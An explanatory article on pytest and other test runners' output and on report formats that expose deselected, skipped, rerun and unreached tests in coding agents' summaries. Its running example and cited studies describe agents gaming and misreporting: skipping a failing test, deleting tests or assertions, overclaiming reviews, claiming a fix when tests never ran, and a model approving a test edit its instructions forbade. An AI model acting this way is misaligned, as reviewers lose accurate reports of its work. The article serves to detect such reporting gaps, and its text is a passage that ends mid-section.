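# Report formats that expose omitted, skipped and rerun tests in coding agents' summaries

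## How a test run becomes a sentence in an agent's summary

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks largely on its own. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and acts on the results. At the end of a task, it writes a closing message or a description of the proposed change. This agent summary often includes a line about testing, such as "all tests pass".

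*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report instead of following each action, which makes the report their main account of what changed. An agent that resumes the task later works from the same report. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they annotated. A line about tests can also mislead without being false if it describes the last run accurately but leaves out tests that a filter removed, tests that the agent chose to skip, and tests that failed until the agent ran them again.

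### Tests, runners and pull requests

A test is a short piece of code that runs other code and compares the result with the expected one. pytest's *Anatomy of a test* divides it into four steps: arrange, act, assert and cleanup. A test for a function that adds 20% tax might set up a price of 100, call the function, assert that the answer is 120, and delete anything it created. If the assertion holds, the test passes. A project's tests make up its test suite, which may contain a few tests or many thousands.

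A test runner is a program that finds tests, runs them, and prints or saves the results. Most of the examples here come from pytest, a widely used runner for Python. Vitest does the same job for JavaScript, and Maven Surefire does it for Java.

When a runner stops, it also returns a number, the exit code, which lets a script or an agent learn the outcome without parsing any text. pytest has seven exit codes. Code 0 means success, and a run that ends with it is a green run. Code 1 means some tests failed, codes 2 to 4 cover interruptions, internal errors and mistyped commands, code 5 means the runner collected no tests, and code 6 means the run exceeded a limit on warnings.

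A pytest run that skips every test still exits with code 0, which signals success. In the source code of an older version of pytest, the main routine returns 1 if any test failed and 5 if there were no tests to run; otherwise the code stays at 0, regardless of how many tests were skipped. This rule is looser than the one in pytest's documentation, where *Exit codes* describes code 0 as "All tests were collected and passed successfully".

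After the agent finishes, its changes can be submitted as a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project into another. Continuous integration (CI) is the service that runs the project's official checks on each proposed change. GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains that the results appear in the pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, they appear under Checks, while the description is under Conversation and the edited lines are under Files changed. A reviewer who reads only the description therefore sees what the agent wrote but not the CI results.

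### Five steps from suite to sentence

A test result passes through collection, selection, execution, the runner's report and the agent's prose, and information can drop out at every step.

Collection is the search for tests. By default, pytest looks in the current directory and its subdirectories for files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`. If a developer names a file `billing_checks.py`, the default search misses it and its tests never enter any count. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* describes a skip call at the top of a file, which developers use, for example, when the tests make sense only on Windows. When pytest reaches this call during collection, it stops reading the file and records one skip, however many tests the file contains.

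Selection narrows the collected tests to those that will run. In pytest, the option `-k` selects tests by name and `-m` selects them by marker, a label such as `slow` that developers attach to a test. A deselected test is one that pytest collected and a filter then removed. The output includes the number of deselected tests, as in the example "collected 4 items / 3 deselected / 1 selected" from pytest's *Working with custom markers*. A filter stored in the project's configuration file applies to every run without anyone typing it. If the command names a file or a single test, pytest collects only what the command names. When someone runs one file out of fifty this way, the output gives a total for that file and no deselected count for the other forty-nine.

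During execution the runner gives each selected test a status. A test can pass, fail, or end in an error if its setup breaks before the test itself begins. A skipped test is one whose body the runner did not execute, or abandoned partway, because of a marker, a condition or a call. An expected failure (pytest prints "xfailed") is a test that someone has marked as known to fail and that does fail. If it passes, it is an unexpected pass ("xpassed"). By default, neither an expected failure nor an unexpected pass makes the run fail. This is deliberate, as pytest presents skips and expected failures as ways of dealing with tests that cannot succeed "while keeping the test suite green". If the run stops early or crashes, the remaining tests, called not-reached tests, have no status.

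The test runner's report condenses what happened in the run. pytest prints one character per test as it goes (a dot for a pass, `F` for a failure, `s` for a skip) and ends with a line of counts. In between, it lists only failures and errors by name by default. To see which tests were skipped and why, the user has to add an option such as `-rs`. In the pytest source code, the quiet option `-q` suppresses the "collected" line, although the closing counts still include deselected tests. Giving `-q` twice suppresses those counts as well.

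The agent then writes its sentence, sometimes from only part of the output. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for style and formatting errors, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean". The line showed that a check had run but not whether it had found errors, and a later check found a formatting error. Even an agent that reads all the output has to choose what to report, since a task usually involves several runs and the summary may have one sentence for all of them.

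### A suite of 412 tests

These losses add up. Suppose a project has 412 collected tests. An agent changes some code and runs the suite with the filter `-m "not slow"`, which deselects 38 tests and leaves 374. In run 1, three of the 374 fail.

The agent then reruns those three tests by name, without changing any code. Two pass and one fails again. The two that passed are flaky, meaning that they both pass and fail on the same code. The agent adds a one-line skip marker above the test that failed again, without finding out why it fails, and reruns the filtered suite.

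| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 412 | 3 | 412 |
| Deselected | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Passed | 343 | 2 | 345 |
| Failed | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Skipped | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| Expected failures | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Unexpected passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exit code | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Apart from the running time, pytest's summary line for run 3 would be:

```
345 passed, 22 skipped, 38 deselected, 6 xfailed, 1 xpassed
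```

The agent's summary reads "all tests pass".

The runner's last report is accurate. Its counts add up to 412, and exit code 0 follows from pytest's rule. On a color terminal, pytest would print the line in yellow as a small warning that it contains an unexpected pass, but the color is lost when an agent captures the output as plain text.

Of the 412 tests in the whole suite, 345 (83.7%) passed. The other 67 were 38 deselected tests, 22 skips, 6 expected failures and 1 unexpected pass. The 22 skips include the test that failed twice, but the summary line doesn't distinguish it from the 21 tests that were skipped from the start. The line also counts the two flaky tests among the 345 passes without showing their earlier failures.

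CI would catch some of this at best. If its command lacks the agent's filter, it will run the 38 slow tests. But the skip marker is now part of the code, so CI will also skip the test that failed twice, and the build can pass. A reviewer could still find the marker under "Files changed". Runs 1 and 2 took place in the agent's own working environment, so the pull request won't show them unless the agent includes a record of them.

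### Omission and false statement

A summary can make a false statement, which conflicts with the record, or an omission, which leaves out something the reader needs even though everything on the page is true. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs and counts examples of both: runs in which the agent claims that the tests pass without having run any, and runs in which it executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

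For the 412-test project, "all 412 tests pass" would be false. "The final run ended with exit code 0" would be true but would omit 67 tests and two failed runs. Whether "all tests pass" is true depends on what "all" covers. Many developers use the phrase loosely to mean that the last run was green, which is true here, but the literal claim is false. Even "every test that ran passed" would be false, because the six expected failures ran and failed.

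Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence does, and they note that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. The record contradicts a literal reading of "all tests pass" for the six expected failures and for the test that failed twice. The claim is unsupported for the 38 deselected tests, which have no results and might all pass.

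Checking an agent's summary only for false statements misses what it leaves out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and used tool records to determine which files each agent had looked at. They sorted incomplete reviews into admissions, where the agent disclosed the gap; omissions, where it did not disclose the gap; and explicit overclaims, where it claimed a full review. Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 36 of 100 runs and had no omissions, while Grok-4.6 overclaimed in 8 and omitted in 54. Grok-4.6 therefore looks much more reliable if only false claims are counted, but it produced more misleading reports overall, 62 to 36. The rates may not carry over from file reviews to test runs, but the scoring problem does. Yang and colleagues make the same point about training, where rewarding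 a model merely for avoiding false claims favors omission.

Omissions may also be harder to agree on. In *DecepEval*, a benchmark for deception by agents, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of human annotators on 100 sampled instances. The judge and the annotators agreed on 97%, and the disagreements mainly involved information that an agent had concealed without stating anything outright. There were too few disagreements for this to be more than weak evidence.

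Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, which raises the question of what the agent was trying to achieve. Smyth and colleagues instead compare the response with the record. This is more useful for test reports because a reader of "all tests pass" doesn't learn about the 67 tests it leaves out, whether the agent meant to hide them, forgot them, or used the phrase as many developers do.

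Four reporting conventions put the missing information back without anyone having to settle what the agent meant:

- A full-suite count sets the 345 passes against a stated total of 412, the denominator.
- A list of tests that did not plainly pass gives a name and a reason for each of the other 67.
- A run history records every run in order, failed ones included, and ties each to a version of the code, so that runs 1 and 2 stay visible.
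- A machine-generated report, meaning a results file or log that the runner wrote, takes the place of the agent's prose.

A complete report on the 412-test task needs all four. For instance, the runner's full output from run 3 would give correct counts for all 412 tests but would not show that one of the 22 skipped tests had failed twice.

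## Stating how many tests the suite contains

A count of 345 passed tests means little until the reader knows what it is out of. At least four totals could serve as the denominator:

- The official suite is every test that the project's CI runs on a proposed change.
- The collected tests are those that the runner found before it applied any filter.
- The selected tests are the collected tests minus the deselected ones.
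- The executed tests are the selected tests minus those that were skipped or not reached.

In the 412-test example, suppose that CI also runs 48 tests in a separate `integration` directory, which the agent's command did not cover. The third run then has four different pass rates:

| Denominator | Calculation | Total | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CI suite | 412 + 48 | 460 | 75.0% |
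| Collected | | 412 | 83.7% |
| Selected | 412 − 38 | 374 | 92.2% |
| Executed | 374 − 22 | 352 | 98.0% |

An agent can raise the pass rate among executed tests by skipping a failing test instead of fixing it. If the agent had not skipped the test that failed twice, 345 of 353 executed tests would have passed, or 97.7%. Skipping it raised that rate to 98.0%, while the pass rate among all collected tests stayed at 83.7%.

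The number of tests in the official suite is the best denominator for deciding whether to merge a change, but an agent can't always run the whole suite because some CI tests need databases or credentials that its machine lacks. The number of collected tests is a workable default if the agent also mentions any CI tests that its command didn't cover.

### Making the counts add up

Every collected test should end up in exactly one category:

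```
collected = deselected + passed + failed + errors + skipped
          + expected failures + unexpected passes + not reached
```

For run 3 this gives 412 = 38 + 345 + 0 + 0 + 22 + 6 + 1 + 0.

pytest doesn't print the number of not-reached tests, but a reader can get it by subtraction. Suppose the agent had used the option `-x`, which stops pytest at the first failure, and the closing line had been "1 failed, 120 passed, 8 skipped, 38 deselected". Those counts add up to 167, so 245 of the 412 tests had no result.

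A shortfall can have other causes. In *Number of collected items exceeds the number of tests executed*, a question to pytest's developers, a user had 263 collected tests but only 220 results (2 failures, 170 passes and 48 skips). An early stop doesn't explain the missing 43, because the user also got 263 collected tests but only 220 listed when asking pytest to list the tests without running them. pytest's source code suggests that one possible cause is a plugin that removes tests without reporting them as deselected. The "collected" number includes every test found, while the list contains only those that remain after filtering.

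The sum can also exceed the total, because pytest's closing line counts reports, and one test can produce several. pytest reports separately on a test's setup, body and cleanup (teardown). If the setup fails, pytest counts one error, but if the teardown fails, it adds an error to the result it has already counted for the body. A test that fails and then has an error during teardown therefore appears as "1 failed, 1 error".

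Subtests, which are separately reported checks inside one test, cause a similar problem. In *Confusing test summary when using subtests*, tsvikas ran three tests with pytest 9.0.0 and got "3 failed, 1 passed". One test passed, one failed outright, and the third contained a failing subtest. Pytest counted that last failure twice, once for the subtest and once for the test containing it.

Smaller discrepancies arise when a file skips itself during collection, which adds one skip but no collected tests, and when the closing line includes a count of warnings, which aren't tests. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, which the agent should include in its summary if it finds one.

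### What runners print by default

Test runners differ in how much of this arithmetic they leave to the reader. The table compares pytest's closing line with examples from Vitest's *Reporters*, Bun's *Test runner* (Bun runs JavaScript programs) and the official Rust documentation. The last row shows the usual output of `go test`, Go's test runner.

| Runner | Example of closing output | Total |
|---|---|---|
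| pytest | `345 passed, 22 skipped, 38 deselected, 6 xfailed, 1 xpassed` | Only in the "collected" line, before the results |
| Vitest | `Tests 4 passed (4)` | In parentheses |
| Bun | `Ran 10 tests across 2 files.` | After "Ran" |
| Rust | `4 passed; 0 failed; 0 ignored; 0 measured; 0 filtered out` | Sum of the five counts |
| Go | `ok example.com/billing 0.012s` | None |

Vitest's format is the easiest to check because it gives the total number of tests in parentheses after the counts. The documentation's example of a finished run shows 16 passed and 4 skipped tests, followed by "(20)". The total includes tests that have no result yet. In an example of a run in progress, 10 of 65 tests have passed and 3 have been skipped, which leaves 52.

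Rust's test runner prints the "filtered out" count even when it is zero. If a filter matches one test out of three, the line ends with "2 filtered out". pytest leaves out any category with no tests in it, so when "deselected" is missing, the reader can't tell whether the run had no filter or someone shortened the line. However, Rust's runner prints a separate line for each test program it builds, so the reader of a large project has to add up the counts.

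Go prints one line per package and, by default, no test counts. If nothing in a package matches the filter, the line still begins with "ok" but ends with "[no tests to run]". If neither the code nor the tests' other inputs have changed since a successful run, Go reuses that result instead of running the tests again, and prints "(cached)" in place of the running time.

Some runners change their output when a coding agent is using them. To save tokens, Vitest switches to a reporter that prints only failed tests and their error messages. This reporter also drops the closing summary, so an agent that relies on the default doesn't get the total that Vitest normally prints there in parentheses. Bun's agent mode hides the lines for passing and skipped tests but keeps the closing counts. The R test runner testthat prints skips and problems as they occur, then the total number of successes.

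Bun's approach seems better than Vitest's for this purpose, since a line of counts uses very few tokens. Users can also set this up themselves. The blog post *your test output is burning tokens* gives settings for Jest, another JavaScript runner, that shorten its output for Claude Code but keep the final count.

### Runs with no tests

"No tests failed" is true of a run that executed no tests. Suppose an agent means to run the billing tests but types `-k biling`. Then pytest deselects all 412 tests and prints "412 deselected" and the running time as its closing line.

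pytest returns exit code 5 in this situation, so the run isn't green. Some projects turn this protection off, for example because they run one command across many packages and some packages have no tests. When a user asked for an option that would make an empty run succeed, a pytest maintainer pointed to an existing plugin, pytest-custom_exit_code, in a discussion that Lightrun reproduces. pytest's own documentation now recommends the same plugin. Jest and Vitest have a built-in option, `--passWithNoTests`. In Go and Rust, a filter that matches nothing produces a successful run without any option.

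With these settings, the exit code is the same for an empty run and a full run in which every test passed, but a report line such as "0 of 412 tests ran" shows that the run was empty.

pytest's closing line used to be even less informative when the user only wanted a list of tests. The option `--collect-only` makes pytest find the tests without running them. In issue 7701 on pytest's tracker, ssbarnea, in *Summary when using collection only is confusing*, complained that such a listing ended with "no tests ran in 1.66s", however many tests pytest had found. With a filter, it ended with "544 deselected" and no number for the tests that remained. pytest printed the full counts before the list, so anyone with more than about 40 to 60 tests had to scroll back to find them.

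Oliveira, in *Improve summary stats when using '--collect-only'*, and a volunteer contributor added the number of collected tests to the closing line. The volunteer's essay, *Improving pytest's --collect-only Output*, also gives the scrolling as the problem to solve. For the 412-test project with the agent's filter, the line would now read:

```
374/412 tests collected (38 deselected)
```

The change applies only to listings. After a real run, pytest's closing line still has no total.

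### Why a total needs a baseline

Suppose the agent had deleted the test that failed twice instead of skipping it. pytest would collect 411 tests, and the categories would add up to that total (38 + 345 + 21 + 6 + 1 = 411). The pass rate would rise from 83.7% to 83.9%. The runner's output would not show that a test was missing, because pytest counts only the tests it finds.

How often coding agents delete tests is uncertain. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved coding agents with 95,759 that had no detectable agent involvement, all from 391 Java projects. Those involving agents deleted tests less often. In a typical project, an estimated 4.6% of test-only pull requests with agent involvement deleted tests, compared with 8.1% of those without. This is evidence against agents routinely deleting tests in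 merged work. It is weaker evidence about work that reviewers rejected, and the comparison doesn't separate deletions that hide a failure from those that remove tests for code that no longer exists.

Deletions were also concentrated in large pull requests, where a reviewer is more likely to overlook them. Milanese and colleagues estimate that, among pull requests that change 1,000 lines, including production code, 9.2% of those with agent support delete tests unrelated to that code, compared with 14.2% of those without. Such deletions are rare in both groups when fewer than 100 lines change.

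In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests and had three models try to repair each one five times. Working alone, the largest model got rid of the defect in 44 of 125 runs by removing a newly added file or otherwise undoing the new feature. Checking only whether the defect was gone would give this model a success rate of 80%, although it repaired the code in only 45% of runs.

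A commercial checker that reported both the defects and any deleted files reduced the number of such runs to 0 for this model. Turning off only the deletion check raised the number to 17 for this model and from 2 to 29 for the medium model.

Wynter's company sells the checker, and the rates don't carry over to deleted tests because the agents in the experiment could not run tests. The same measurement problem still applies to deleted tests, because a check can distinguish a repair from a removal only if it compares the final state with the starting state.

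The same comparison helps when a whole file is missing from the run. Suppose 45 of the 412 tests are in `test_billing.py` and the agent's change breaks an import in that file. pytest can't load the file, so it prints "collected 367 items / 1 error" and aborts the run with exit code 2, which is hard to miss. But if the agent adds `--ignore=tests/test_billing.py` to get past the error, the next run collects 367 tests, reports no error and no extra deselected tests, and can pass. A reader will notice the missing tests only if they know that the suite used to have 412.

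The total can also change when the amount of testing barely does. A parametrized test is one function that the runner repeats with different inputs, and pytest counts each input as a test. If 120 of the 412 tests come from one function that checks date formats, the suite has only 293 test functions. An agent that adds 88 more dates raises the total to 500 and, if they all pass, the pass rate to 86.6%, without testing any other part of the program. Shortening the list has the opposite effect, and a one-line edit can remove a hundred tests.

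Large projects often split a suite across machines to save time. Bun's `--shard=2/4` option, for example, runs the second of four parts. If each of four machines runs 103 of the 412 tests, each prints a total of 103, and the reader has to add them up. If one machine never reports, the totals from the other three add up to 309 with no failures.

Bun can also divide the tests by how long they took in earlier runs, and its documentation warns that the parts add up to the whole suite only if every machine reads the same timing files. Vitest can merge the results from several machines into one report, but the reader still needs an expected total to compare with the merged one. If three machines run the same 412 tests on Linux, macOS and Windows, they produce 1,236 results from only 412 tests.

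All these cases need a baseline test count from before the change. The natural choice is to count the tests in the commit the agent started from, using the same command and settings. A later commit is unsuitable because the agent may already have deleted a test by then.

A difference between two totals can still hide a deletion. A page from the Eclipse project's CI service, Eclipse's *Test Result*, prints "6 tests (±0)", which would look the same if someone had added one test and removed another. This matters for agents in particular, since the agent-supported pull requests that Milanese and colleagues examined added tests at least ten times as often as they deleted them. An agent that deletes one failing test and writes three new ones raises the total from 412 to 414. The report should therefore give additions and removals separately:

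```
412 tests before the change, 3 added, 1 removed, 414 now
```

In pytest, `--collect-only -q` prints the name of each test, and comparing the lists from the two commits shows how many tests were added and removed. A renamed test appears as one removal and one addition. Passing `-q` twice prints the number of tests in each file instead, which is enough to show that `test_billing.py` has disappeared.

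A lower total can be legitimate, since a change that removes a feature should usually remove its tests too. The baseline misses any test that the agent writes, sees fail and deletes within the same task, because that test is in neither list.

### When the full suite takes too long

Running only the tests closest to a change is often sensible, because large suites can take hours and an agent that reran everything after each edit would be slow and expensive.

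An agent can count the tests in the full suite without running them by using pytest's `--collect-only` option, which just loads the test files. In ssbarnea's example, pytest took 1.67 seconds to go through a suite from which it deselected 544 tests. Collection will take longer in projects whose test files load large libraries, but an agent needs to do it only at the start and end of a task.

The way in which an agent narrows a run also matters. The command `pytest tests/test_billing.py` prints only "collected 45 items", whereas `pytest -k test_billing` can select the same 45 tests by name and prints:

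```
collected 412 items / 367 deselected / 45 selected
```

The second command is somewhat slower because it has to load every test file, but its output includes the full count. The agent can then write "45 of 412 tests ran, and all 45 passed", and a reviewer can see that the other 367 still need to run in CI.

Some suites can't be counted exactly before they run. Go and pytest create subtests only while the parent test is running, so a listing can't include them. An agent can still count the parent tests, as long as it uses the same unit for the baseline and the final total.

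## Listing tests that were deselected or skipped

In the final run of the 412-test example, pytest deselected 38 tests and skipped 22. Besides the counts, a reviewer needs the names of these 60 tests and the reasons they were left out to judge whether any of them matter to the change. The kind of reason depends on whether the test was deselected or skipped.

### Three ways for a test not to run

The person who starts the run or the person who wrote the project's settings can deselect a test. Besides the filters `-k` and `-m`, pytest offers `--deselect`, which removes one specific test. Deselecting a test on the command line affects only that run.

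Skips are written into the test code. An unconditional marker skips the test on every machine. A conditional marker skips it only on machines that meet the author's condition, such as "skip unless this is Windows". A test can also skip itself if a package it needs isn't installed. In the last two cases, the same code can skip a test on the agent's machine and run it in CI.

A run misses some tests when `-x`, a time limit or a crash ends it early, and misses all of them when an error at startup stops it. Nobody chooses which individual tests are missed this way.

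| Status | Who decides | What pytest shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deselected | The author of the command or settings | A count, but no names |
| Skipped | The author of the test code, sometimes together with the machine | A count, plus locations and reasons on request |
| Not reached | Nobody decides test by test | At most a notice that the run stopped |

The deselected count doesn't include paths excluded with `--ignore`, an option covered in pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery*. A report should still list these paths next to the deselected tests, because someone excluded them on purpose.

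The three statuses require different follow-up. A reviewer can run deselected tests with one more command. Running a skipped test requires a different machine or an edit to the code, and a test the run didn't reach has to wait until someone fixes whatever stopped the run.

The difference between skipping and deselecting a test also affects CI runs after the agent has finished. Suppose the agent had left the code alone and excluded the test that failed twice by adding `--deselect` to the command for run 3. The closing line would have read "345 passed, 21 skipped, 39 deselected, 6 xfailed, 1 xpassed", which looks just as harmless as the original. But CI would then have run the test and probably failed, whereas the skip marker prevents CI from running it.

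### A startup error in Django

An agent can report success even if its run never reached the tests and so gave no evidence of whether they would pass. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) compared agents' claims with the results of the required checks in 118 attempts by two models to repair software bugs. If the runner broke down before it entered a test, Gao recorded the result as UNKNOWN rather than as a failure.

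One of the bugs was in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The model Devstral Small 2 edited `call_command`, a function that runs Django's administrative commands, using a name that the file didn't import. Django's test runner calls that function while starting up, so the runner failed before reaching either requested test suite. Both suites' results were UNKNOWN, but the agent claimed it had fixed the bug.

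The repair might have been correct apart from the missing import. To check, Gao started Django with the original function and restored the agent's version just before the tests began. Both checks then ran and failed. The other model, Qwen3-Coder, also broke startup in three attempts at the same bug. Its versions also failed both checks once Gao got past startup, but the agent didn't claim a fix in those attempts.

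An UNKNOWN result can hide either a pass or a failure. Gao also planted two faults, one that affected only startup and one that affected every call to the function. Both gave UNKNOWN in a normal run. When Gao used the original function for startup, the check passed with the first fault and failed with the second. A report therefore needs a separate "not reached" status, because counting such tests as passes or failures would be a guess.

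In a separate demonstration, Gao ran a helper script from Superpowers, a collection of procedures for coding agents, on a machine without npm, which the script needed to start the tests. The script could end with "all tests clean" even though neither test had run. Gao set up this failure deliberately, and the Django case is one unsupported claim about one bug, so neither shows how common the problem is.

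For the Django task, one line would have been enough to contradict the agent's claim:

```
Not reached: both requested suites (error in call_command at startup)
```

### What pytest lists

Pytest can print a block headed "short test summary info" before its closing line. The `-r` option sets which test statuses the block includes, using one letter for each. According to pytest's documentation, the default is `fE`, for failures and errors. If a run has neither, pytest omits the block. The agent's green run 3 therefore showed the number 22 but not which tests it referred to.

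The option `-ra` lists everything except passes, so it adds skips, expected failures and unexpected passes to the default failures and errors. It is safer than `-rs`, which replaces the default and so lists skips but drops failures and errors. An agent can add `-q` to shorten the output without suppressing the list.

For run 3, the part of the list that covers skips might look like this:

```
SKIPPED [16] tests/conftest.py:31: no test database
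SKIPPED [1] tests/test_billing.py: unconditional skip
SKIPPED [5] tests/test_paths.py:12: runs only on Windows
```

Three lines cover 22 tests because pytest groups skips that have the same reason and location. The number in brackets shows how many tests each line covers. The five Windows skips come from one parametrized test with five inputs. The 16 database skips come from several test files, but all use a setup function in `conftest.py` that skips the test if it can't find a database, and pytest reports the location of the skip call in that function.

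None of these lines contains the name of a test. The second line reports the agent's new skip. The agent gave no reason, so pytest filled in "unconditional skip". The line looks no more important than the old ones above and below it.

Folding can also hide a new skip. If the agent had made the failing test use the database setup function, the test would have been skipped because there was no database. The first line would have started with `[17]` instead of `[16]`, and no new line would have appeared.

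The option `--no-fold-skipped` prevents this by giving each skipped test its own line, with its full name:

```
SKIPPED tests/test_billing.py::test_refund_rounding - Skipped: unconditional skip
```

Running pytest with `-v` also shows names and reasons, but it scatters the 22 skips among hundreds of other results.

Pytest's `-r` option has no letter for deselected tests, and its reporter counts them but never prints their names. To get the names, an agent can reverse the filter and list the tests that match. For example, if the run used `-m "not slow"`, the agent can list the deselected tests with `pytest -m slow --collect-only -q`.

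Some projects have set pytest to show more than it does by default. FreeIPA is open-source software for managing users and their access rights on a network. In *pytest: Show extra summary information for all except passed tests*, Levin changed FreeIPA's setup, reasoning that it would be helpful to see skipped tests, expected failures and unexpected passes as well. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, did the same for its Python packages. Górny (2021), in *python-utils-r1.eclass*, gave better build logs as the reason.

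Other projects can do this by adding `-ra` to the default options in their pytest settings file. Every run then prints the list, whether or not the agent passes the flag.

### What each entry should contain

Even the unfolded list lacks one piece of information that a reviewer needs, namely whether the skip was there before the change. A complete entry has four parts:

- The test's identifier is its full name, including the file, so that a reader can copy it into a command.
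- The status is deselected, skipped or not reached. (The same list can hold expected failures, which need some extra information.)
- The reason is the text of the skip, the filter that removed the test, or the error that ended the run.
- The last part states whether this status is new in the change.

New entries go first, each with its own name. Older ones can share a line if they have the same reason. For the 412-test example, the list could read:

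```
New in this change: 1
  tests/test_billing.py::test_refund_rounding
  Skipped by a marker added in this task. Failed in runs 1 and 2,
  cause unknown.

Skipped before this change: 21
  16  no test database on this machine
   5  run only on Windows

Deselected in this run: 38
  -m "not slow"; to run them: pytest -m slow
```

The first entry should affect the decision to merge, because nobody knows why the test fails. The 21 older skips were already in the project's accepted code, so they usually add little to a review of this change.

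The 38 deselected tests have their own heading because they were excluded by the filter for that run, not by the code. If the project normally uses that filter, for example to leave slow tests to CI, the report only needs to give the filter and the count. If the agent made up the filter during the task, and particularly if the filter excludes a test by name, the report should name the tests and explain why the agent left them out.

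To find out which skips are new, an agent has to run the suite on the starting commit, using the same machine, and compare the skipped tests by name. Just listing the tests gives a baseline for the test count but not for skips. The folded list is unsuitable for this comparison because many of its entries contain line numbers, so adding lines at the top of a file can make old skips below them look new.

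Searching the edited lines for the word "skip" is much faster, and it would have found the marker in the example. But it misses skips caused by edits elsewhere. For example, if the agent removes a package from the project's requirements, tests that are set to skip when the package is missing will stop running, even though the agent hasn't edited a test file. When a full baseline run would take too long, the search is a reasonable substitute as long as the agent discloses in the report that it used it.

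### Hard cases

The 16 database skips are legitimate, since the tests can't run without a database and CI may well have one. They are also old, so they normally belong in the lower part of the list. However, an old skip should move to the top if the test covers code that the agent changed. If the agent's task was to rewrite a database query, for example, these 16 tests are probably the ones that check the new code, and the 345 passes are little evidence that it works.

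If the database was instead running at the start of the task and then stopped, the final run has 16 new skips that no edit caused. The report should list them as new and give the stopped database as the reason. The agent can often clear them by restarting the database and rerunning the tests.

**A marker that the agent added** can be justified, for instance if the user asked for it or if the test depends on an outside service that has shut down. But the agent also writes the reason for the marker. In the example, it could have written "flaky", and pytest would have listed that as the reason, even though the test had failed in both runs and there was no evidence that it was flaky. For a marker added during the current task, the report should include the test's last result and, if the test failed, the error message.

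A rule against skips may also push an agent toward edits that are harder to see. In a scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a release owner wants to disable a test that is blocking a release. Claude Opus 5.5 refuses because it is the suite's only test function. The owner then proposes commenting out only the failing line, and the model approves, although its instructions forbid changes to tests.

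The check in that scenario was faulty, and turning it off wouldn't have marked any player of the game wrong. But after an edit like this, a test runner reports an ordinary pass if the test's remaining lines succeed. The missing check won't appear in a list of skipped and deselected tests, so a reviewer has to look at the edited test code.

If a project skips 600 of its 4,000 tests, few people will read all 600 names in a pull request. The agent's report can instead name each new skip, group the old ones by reason, and attach the full list as a file.

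The weakness of this approach is that a skip counts as new only until it is merged. The next agent's baseline then includes it as one of 601 old skips. A project with 600 skips has probably been through this many times. A ticket number or expiry date in the skip reason makes it easier to return to the test later, but only if the project checks them.

### How often agents disable tests

Few studies directly measure how often agents add skip markers. In the clearest of them, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) were given three-step tasks in 20 small web applications. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps and added no skip markers.

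Zero cases in 504 steps would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% if the steps were independent. But they came from 168 three-step tasks in the same 20 applications, so they were not independent, and the true rate could be higher.

The experiment's setting limits this result more than its sample size does. Dhuri wrote the applications for the experiment, and their main files had between 57 and 123 lines. The agents passed more than 90% of the hidden tests, so they probably seldom faced a test that kept failing for reasons they couldn't work out, which is when they would have the most reason to skip it. The result is good evidence that these agents don't routinely add skips, but little evidence of what they do when they are stuck in a large, old project.

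Dhuri also found 45 steps in which agents had deleted assertions from existing tests, 101 lines in total. Some of these deletions may have been necessary because the task changed how the program should behave. The agent's version never passed in a step where the application's original tests failed, which suggests that the agents weren't removing assertions to hide failures.

Evidence from real projects is less direct. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,821 pull requests involving agents with 1,248 by humans, all of which changed tests. It counted ten signs of poor test code, including ignored tests (tests that someone has switched off). Four of the signs differed significantly between the groups, but ignored tests did not.

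The published averages can't settle the question, however, because they almost certainly contain a copying error. They show an increase of 1.607 ignored tests per agent pull request, compared with 0.153 for humans, but all four figures in the agent row are identical to those for a different sign, unexplained numbers in test code.

Other ways of disabling tests also seem to be uncommon in merged work. In the larger study of 391 Java projects, Milanese and colleagues found that 0.79% of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests had lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% in human ones. A few projects accounted for most of these cases, and some may be harmless, since a developer can move assertions into a helper function. The study doesn't establish that agents weaken tests more often than humans do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which agents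 had changed test files and found that only 3 fixes removed tests.

Agents also seem unlikely to leave out a test that the task explicitly requires. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed four frontier models at points in a task where a required check had not yet run, and none submitted the work without running it. Their usual mistake was running too many tests. But the experiment included only tasks in which the required tests could pass, so it doesn't show what the models do when they can't get a test to pass.

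As with deleted tests, studies of merged work miss changes that reviewers rejected, but from the available numbers, few changes appear to add a skip. The list of new skips would then read "none" in most reports, and when it does include a test, a reviewer should have time to open the code and check the reason.

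## Listing expected failures and unexpected passes

The final run of the 412-test example also includes seven tests marked `xfail`, pytest's marker for known failures. Six failed as expected, and one unexpectedly passed.

Unlike skipped tests, tests marked as expected failures normally run. Run 3 is therefore evidence that six checks currently fail, but it gives no evidence about whether the 22 skipped tests would pass. In *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, Ganssle (2021) recommends skips for tests that aren't supposed to work on a given machine, such as a Windows test on Linux, and expected failures for tests that should pass but don't yet.

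Pytest can also report an expected failure without running the whole test:

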